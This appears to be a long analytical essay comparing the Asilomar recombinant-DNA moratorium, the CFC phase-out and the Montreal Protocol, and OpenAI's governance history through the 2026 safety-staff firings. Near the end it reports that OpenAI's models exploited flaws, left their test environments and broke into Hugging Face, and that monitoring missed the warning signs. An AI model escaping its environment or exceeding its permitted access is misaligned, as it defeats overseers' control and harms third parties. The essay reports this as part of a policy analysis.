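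On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and said the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and by lunchtime the next day the meeting had approved it with only four or five votes against. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the call for a moratorium, were among those opposed.

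The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most research to resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four containment levels, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and used only organisms that had passed rigorous tests to show they could not spread. The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

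A new NIH committee adopted these recommendations as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the meeting. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one. The middle biological level required a strain of *E. coli* so unlikely to survive outside the laboratory that, on average, only one cell in 100 million would do so.

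### Why the pause held

Molecular biologists competed fiercely, but competition did not break the moratorium. In 1971 Watson had threatened to force Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, to hand over hybrid viruses that Lewis considered hazardous. But scientists were competing for discoveries and reputation, and one who published a forbidden experiment would have lost some of the reputation it was meant to earn. The field was also small enough for news of a violation to spread. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for MIRI of what the episode could teach people worried about AI, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's suspicion that agreement was easier then than it would be now because the field was small and commercial pressure was weaker.

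Very little money depended on the work. A few companies sent people to Asilomar, but nobody had a product to sell, and human insulin from engineered bacteria was not announced until 1978. A delay set researchers back some months on a promising project but did not put anyone out of business.

Academic laboratories followed the rules after Asilomar because the NIH paid for the great majority of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke its guidelines. In 1974, when no funder was enforcing anything, they had stopped work because of social pressure, and it helped that the request was modest. The moratorium covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, with a conference already promised to review it. Grace notes that Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

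The scientists asking for restraint were also the ones who would have to exercise it. Berg and his colleagues were leaders of the field, several of them future Nobel laureates, and they gave up their own experiments first. On the six levels, they went from private worry to changed conduct in three years without persuading a legislature. They also had a selfish reason for restraint, since many scientists expected outsiders to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. *Trust in Science*, a study of later calls to ban some forms of gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

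### Who was not at the table

Critics objected that the scientists had decided a public question among themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter saying that the profession could not regulate this work wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy and "making it in private" (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

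The organisers had also concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces a similar change in the wider American debate, from the ethics of altering human nature to the regulation of research and the danger of escaping microbes. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers' choice was deliberate, because time was short and the other applications were still speculative.

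A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since the participants shared the knowledge they needed to settle questions about containment. It also served their interests. Grace reports that Pollack, who had made the first telephone call, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. A group chosen largely for its expertise in the experiments was likely to conclude that most of them should go ahead.

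### Cambridge and Congress

The public joined the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings in the summer of 1976. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows how Vellucci turned a question of national research policy into one of public health, which a city had clear power to regulate. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

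The council declared a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board questioned experts for months and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions, including health monitoring of laboratory workers. The council agreed in February, banned P4 experiments and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' committees. The residents, who had no training in the subject, ended up close to the scientists' position, but with somewhat stricter and legally enforceable rules.

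Companies later found the ordinance useful. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it considered neighbouring towns without rules riskier than Cambridge, where "the battle" was over. Biogen negotiated with the city to restore the ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident. Vellucci also came round, privately assuring the head of another firm that he wanted its jobs and taxes, but warning him to expect harsh criticism at the public hearing.

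In Washington, Kennedy's first bill, for a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, passed the Senate in May 1976 but not the House. Spivak and colleagues count 14 further bills on recombinant DNA between the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. The most ambitious, also Kennedy's, would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

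Some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now worked to stop that bill. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported at the time that new findings had convinced them the research was safe. They also worried that Congress would let states and cities impose even tighter limits. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules, and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened that clause.

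The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. By then specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer wrote that millions had been done without a documented hazard to public health.

The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop for a while, but not that their safeguards would have worked. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. The moratorium also didn't test whether scientists would have accepted a permanent halt if closer study had made the experiments look more dangerous. Grace doubts that a mere impression of moderate danger would have been enough to persuade them.

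### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that chemists developed around 1930 as safe refrigerants. They do not burn, are barely toxic, and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and, above all, spray cans.

Because CFCs are so stable, they survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that the same ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom then sets off a cycle:

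Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and plankton. Because CFCs are long-lived, the damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

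### From spray cans to a stalemate

Rowland and Molina publicly called for a ban within months of publishing, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the government for one. Industry answered that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

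Many consumers stopped buying aerosols before the government acted, and the household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC propellants. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but other propellants were already on sale, some of them cheaper, and shoppers could buy roll-on deodorants instead of sprays.

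Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy alternative, and progress stopped there. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration shelved the proposal. For a while, the science seemed to support the industry's position. The National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes. World production, which had fallen after the aerosol bans, began to rise again.

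### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. Two months earlier, governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

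Negotiations over real limits began the following year, and in September 1986 the American industry alliance, with DuPont's backing, said it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont had several reasons. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate, so American producers might face rules that did not bind their European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. DuPont also said that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if regulation made them worth developing, and the company was better placed than most to sell them. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

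Some members of the Reagan administration still resisted limits. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped supporters of limits. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of 20% and, by the end of the century, 50%. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply.

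In March 1988 DuPont's chairman rejected a request from three senators that the company honour its 1975 promise. Less than three weeks later, a large scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated northern latitudes, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

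### Which explanation fits

The discovery of the ozone hole cannot fully explain the limits, though it is the popular explanation. The aerosol ban came seven years before it. The cause of the hole was still in dispute during the Montreal talks, and researchers did not release the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine until two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the talks did not rest on the Antarctic findings. Still, the hole surely made delay harder to defend, and measured ozone losses clearly drove the decision to go from halving production to ending it.

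The availability of substitutes explains the order of events better. Governments first banned the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace, and left refrigeration alone until producers thought they could replace CFCs there too. But the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont slowed its research into them when the threat of rules faded and sped it up when the threat returned.

The industry's concentration also mattered. Around twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so regulators could count what they produced, and a handful of executives could change the industry's position. Concentration had also made it easy for the industry to organise against rules between 1980 and 1986, so it helped only once the largest firm saw an advantage in a treaty.

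The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the American government supported the protocol largely because it was a good bargain for Americans. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion over the period to 2165, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States cut CFCs alone, the agency estimated, the benefits would exceed $1.3 trillion. Such long-range estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but no plausible correction would have made the costs exceed the benefits. The race argument had little force because the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone.

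Other governments had a self-interested reason to stay out, since each could have enjoyed a thicker ozone layer while its factories supplied the countries that had stopped making CFCs. The protocol countered this by banning imports of CFCs, and later of products containing them, from countries outside it, so a producer that stayed out would lose most of its market. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries for the cost of switching, and China and India joined soon after. The trade penalties probably kept the first agreement from collapsing, though they did not bring it about.

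The aerosol ban passed because alternatives were cheap and the public was alarmed. DuPont then went from opposing common rules to supporting them because American regulation had become likely. Advocates deserve a good share of the credit, since Rowland and Molina supplied the theory and a lawsuit helped make regulation likely.

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the technology | A small field of academic laboratories, most of them dependent on one funder | About twenty chemical companies, with DuPont the largest |
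| How visible the harm was | Hypothetical throughout; none ever appeared | Theoretical until 1985, then measured over Antarctica and later elsewhere |
| What stopping cost | A delay of about seven months to some experiments | Little for spray cans; more for refrigeration, until substitutes arrived |
| Time from warning to rule | Under two years to interim NIH rules, three to full guidelines | Four years to the US aerosol ban, thirteen to the Montreal Protocol |

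Frontier AI, like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, has few producers, but they compete for a far larger market and are based in countries that also compete militarily. AI systems have caused visible harm, though not the loss of control that advocates fear most, and no instrument measures how close that is. Stopping would cost the leading companies their main business rather than 2% of revenue, and nobody has a substitute that offers the benefits of more capable models without the risk. Advocates have been warning for about two decades without winning a limit comparable to the cuts agreed in Montreal.

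## OpenAI, from its founding to the dismissal of Sam Altman

In the 2000s nobody sold an AI product that a legislature could have regulated. People who worried about superintelligence therefore tried to persuade the engineers who might one day build it and the rich people who might pay to make it safe. They hoped that whoever came closest to AGI would already understand the danger. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, raised money from Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. It also ran conferences where donors, programmers and philosophers met.

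### DeepMind, a book and a conference

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Their first investor was Thiel, who, according to Landau-Taylor, had met one of them at a Singularity Institute event. Tallinn invested soon afterwards. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than earn a return. When Google bought DeepMind that year, the founders got it to promise an ethics board, which reportedly met once.

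Also in 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and that its goals would then determine humanity's future. Musk recommended the book to his followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended it. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

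The Future of Life Institute had brought together many of the people involved in Puerto Rico a month earlier. The researchers there agreed on an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. The letter did not call for a slowdown, which helps explain why so many people in the industry signed it. Two of the signatories, Musk and the neural-network researcher Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI later that year.

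Altman explained the reasoning in a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in court. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened in December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Altman gave a similar reason in 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*, he said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

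Advocates had therefore won agreement and public statements from some of the most capable people in technology within about a year. Weak arguments cannot have been the obstacle here. Altman and Musk accepted the danger and made the race argument at the same time, before their company existed.

### A board seat and a rival company

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

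OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. But OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were giving. Musk left in 2018 after he and Altman had both sought to run the company. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

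Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. A later round included $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked for him, took his seat.

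### Did the warnings create the companies?

Landau-Taylor argues from this history that advocates "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". Advocates told ambitious people that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and some of those people then tried to build it. The movement went on to give the companies money and recruits. From 2015, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences, and prominent advocates did not turn publicly against the companies until about 2022.

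According to Landau-Taylor, people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, including the then head of MIRI, why raising awareness would not simply speed up the research they feared. Both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. Landau-Taylor expects governments to repeat the pattern by funding military AI once advocates convince them of its power. His argument does not depend on the danger being real, and he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

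Altman confirmed part of the story in February 2023, when he posted that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic and may have exaggerated, but he was describing his own decision, and the investments and the 2015 letter also support his account.

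It is harder to establish whether AI would have developed much more slowly without the advocates. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google bought their small company the next year, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of these developments depended on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Google also built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but held back from a general release until ChatGPT's success put pressure on it to compete. Without OpenAI, companies would probably have built similar models some years later, with different people in charge. Even a delay of a few years would matter to many advocates, who now want one more than almost anything else.

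Another defence is that people who cared about safety did useful work inside the companies. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. The method made language models more helpful, easier to control and easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same technique, so one of the field's best safety results also helped to start the commercial boom.

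Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful company at the frontier would lead its rivals to take more care too, and there is some evidence that it has. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued comparable frameworks within eight months. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, Altman matched the promise the same day.

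Anthropic's caution gave OpenAI a better example to follow, but competition from Anthropic also gave it another reason to hurry. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that some employees who complained to management about poor security concluded that their leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

Landau-Taylor's account of who inspired and funded these companies is well supported. He goes further and suggests that nobody has accelerated AI more than the advocates, but he gives too little weight to Google and to the advances of 2012. He also assumes that advocates want to delay AI until governments become wiser, but many of them want time for technical research, which accumulates even under a bad government.

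### What the board could do, and why it acted

By late 2023, safety-minded people held, through OpenAI's nonprofit board, a power that no advocate had held before. The board controlled the for-profit company, and its duty was to the mission of safe and beneficial AGI rather than to investors, whom OpenAI had advised to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft had no seat on the board, though it had committed $13 billion by then, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

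The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Sutskever. The others were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora.

Much of the evidence about their reasons came out later, in the press and at the Musk trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader, according to The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, paused for a long time and answered "Not always" when asked in a recorded deposition whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023.

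Sutskever sent fellow directors about seventy pages of messages and notes alleging that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about safety procedures. He sent them as disappearing messages, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In late 2022, for example, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of an upcoming model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

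The trial did not settle whether these accounts were fair. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, Altman joined a video call and learned that the other directors, without Brockman, had voted to dismiss him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned that evening, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

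On Saturday employees and executives pressed the directors for details and got none. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors began lobbying for Altman's return. One executive warned the directors that they would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Toner reportedly replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, but it horrified the staff. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but no deal resulted.

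Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who had taken Altman's side, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.

By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. By evening more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

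Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back.

The law firm investigating the dismissal finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. The lawyers found that the board had acted within its discretion, and that it dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. They also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

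### Why formal authority failed

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. Almost everything of value in the company was in its employees' heads or on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had licensed much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building the same models at a company with no charitable mission and no board able to stop them. Some employees reportedly did not want to work at Microsoft, but the directors could not risk testing the staff's threat to leave.

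The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. This does not prove that the employees acted out of greed, since many were loyal to Altman and nobody had given them a reason for the firing. But OpenAI had set up its board to resist financial pressure while paying its staff in a way that exposed them to it. At the 2026 trial, Brockman valued his own stake at about $30 billion. In 2025 he had been among the first backers of the super PAC network Leading the Future.

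The directors did the most avoidable damage by saying so little. They had months of evidence but published only a single phrase to explain the dismissal. Toner later said they had acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had known. Secrecy may have been needed until the vote, but it left them without allies afterward, because they had not prepared Microsoft, the senior staff or any public official. Senator McMahon's 1945 bill had given the atomic scientists something to rally people around, but OpenAI's directors had nothing comparable once they had used their vote.

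It is unclear whether safety was the issue. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, which is consistent with Lightcap's message and the lawyers' findings. However, a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it, and at least one of the alleged deceptions concerned a safety approval. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and asked governments to regulate instead. OpenAI's new directors replied that outside reviewers had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary.

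### Safety staff and a broken promise

More than 700 employees acting together had reversed Altman's dismissal in five days, but there were never that many safety researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI had created a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

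Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) recounts that Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been struggling for computing resources. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received its promised share of computing resources and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI explained the closure by saying it was spreading the team's members across its research groups. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

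The same spring, OpenAI released GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o). Three people told *The Washington Post*, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Before the testing began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners on safety.

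Staff did win one clear victory that month. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's leaders, refused to sign, at a likely cost of most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the practice, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises. This counts as changed conduct, the top level of influence, and there is good evidence that the complaint caused the change. The complaint was concrete and easy to understand, and conceding it did almost nothing to weaken OpenAI in its race with other companies.

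### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed.

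OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) attributes an estimate of up to a 70% chance of catastrophe to the group, but the figure was Kokotajlo's own. The group's letter, which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed, asked for much less than a risk that high would justify. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

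Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four stayed anonymous. Most of their colleagues seemed content under Altman's restored leadership, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Jobs at the company remained highly sought after, so a researcher who resigned in protest was easy to replace. Resigning also meant losing influence over later decisions.

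### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated mission against profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but lost control of it. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than donors would supply and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

Twelve former employees filed a brief opposing the plan in Musk's lawsuit. Others joined Hinton and a group of legal scholars in writing to oppose it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of concerns about the company's governance and leadership, which Fortune (2025) described that June.

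OpenAI had already given way on the main point in May 2025, when it said, after discussions with the two attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The new structure took effect in October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under conditions set by the attorneys general, those directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee can halt a release.

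This was a more durable result than the 2023 board achieved. The attorneys general could refuse permission, and unlike the directors they did not depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's staff. Former employees had helped make the case for the attorneys general's decision. The advocates' victory was still partial, because the cap on investors' returns disappeared and nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. The foundation can still dismiss the chief executive, but employees could again threaten to leave with him.

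### Warnings before the breakout

The disputes sharpened in 2026. In one week that February, a researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a feature for erotic conversations. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

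Two employees emailed top OpenAI executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told *The New York Times* that no extra security followed, according to the *Times* report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to the *Times* report, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

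OpenAI's own findings support this complaint about lax security. Its August report on the breach showed that it had missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In October, OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on records of the incident, and the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. So better monitoring, which the two employees had asked for, could plausibly have stopped it.

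Former staff said that concerns about OpenAI's security went back years. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, employees told top leaders and the board that outsiders could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily, AsiaOne reported, citing five people. Anyone with access to the main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI said that it keeps its most sensitive work separately under strict controls and invests heavily in security. In August 2026, the month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure, according to one source. Years of complaints had not led to such a shift.

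At the end of July, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Three dismissals

By 2 October 2026, the press was reporting that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling confidential information (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI fires three safety employees over alleged mishandling of confidential information*). Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside safety organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up. The term was central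 to that summer's open letter from employees of AI companies.

In WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), each employee described the dismissal differently. Korbak said managers told him, only verbally, that OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

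OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter to its safety leadership, including that it keep its promises to outside evaluators.

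OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, it found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Any company might worry about staff holding unrecorded conversations with an outside group that was investigating it. But many people who care about privacy use this setting, and a deleted message cannot show whether anyone leaked a secret. OpenAI has not published specific evidence, so its account remains as hard to check as the researchers'.

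The firings could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was right about the rules. Outside evaluation works only if safety staff talk to the evaluators, and staff now have reason to wonder which conversations could get them fired. The three had warned of this in their letter. David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned the same week and wrote that frontier companies need to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

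The dispute reached Congress on 29 October, when twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to maintain its pause in training its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They were in the minority and could not compel him to do either.

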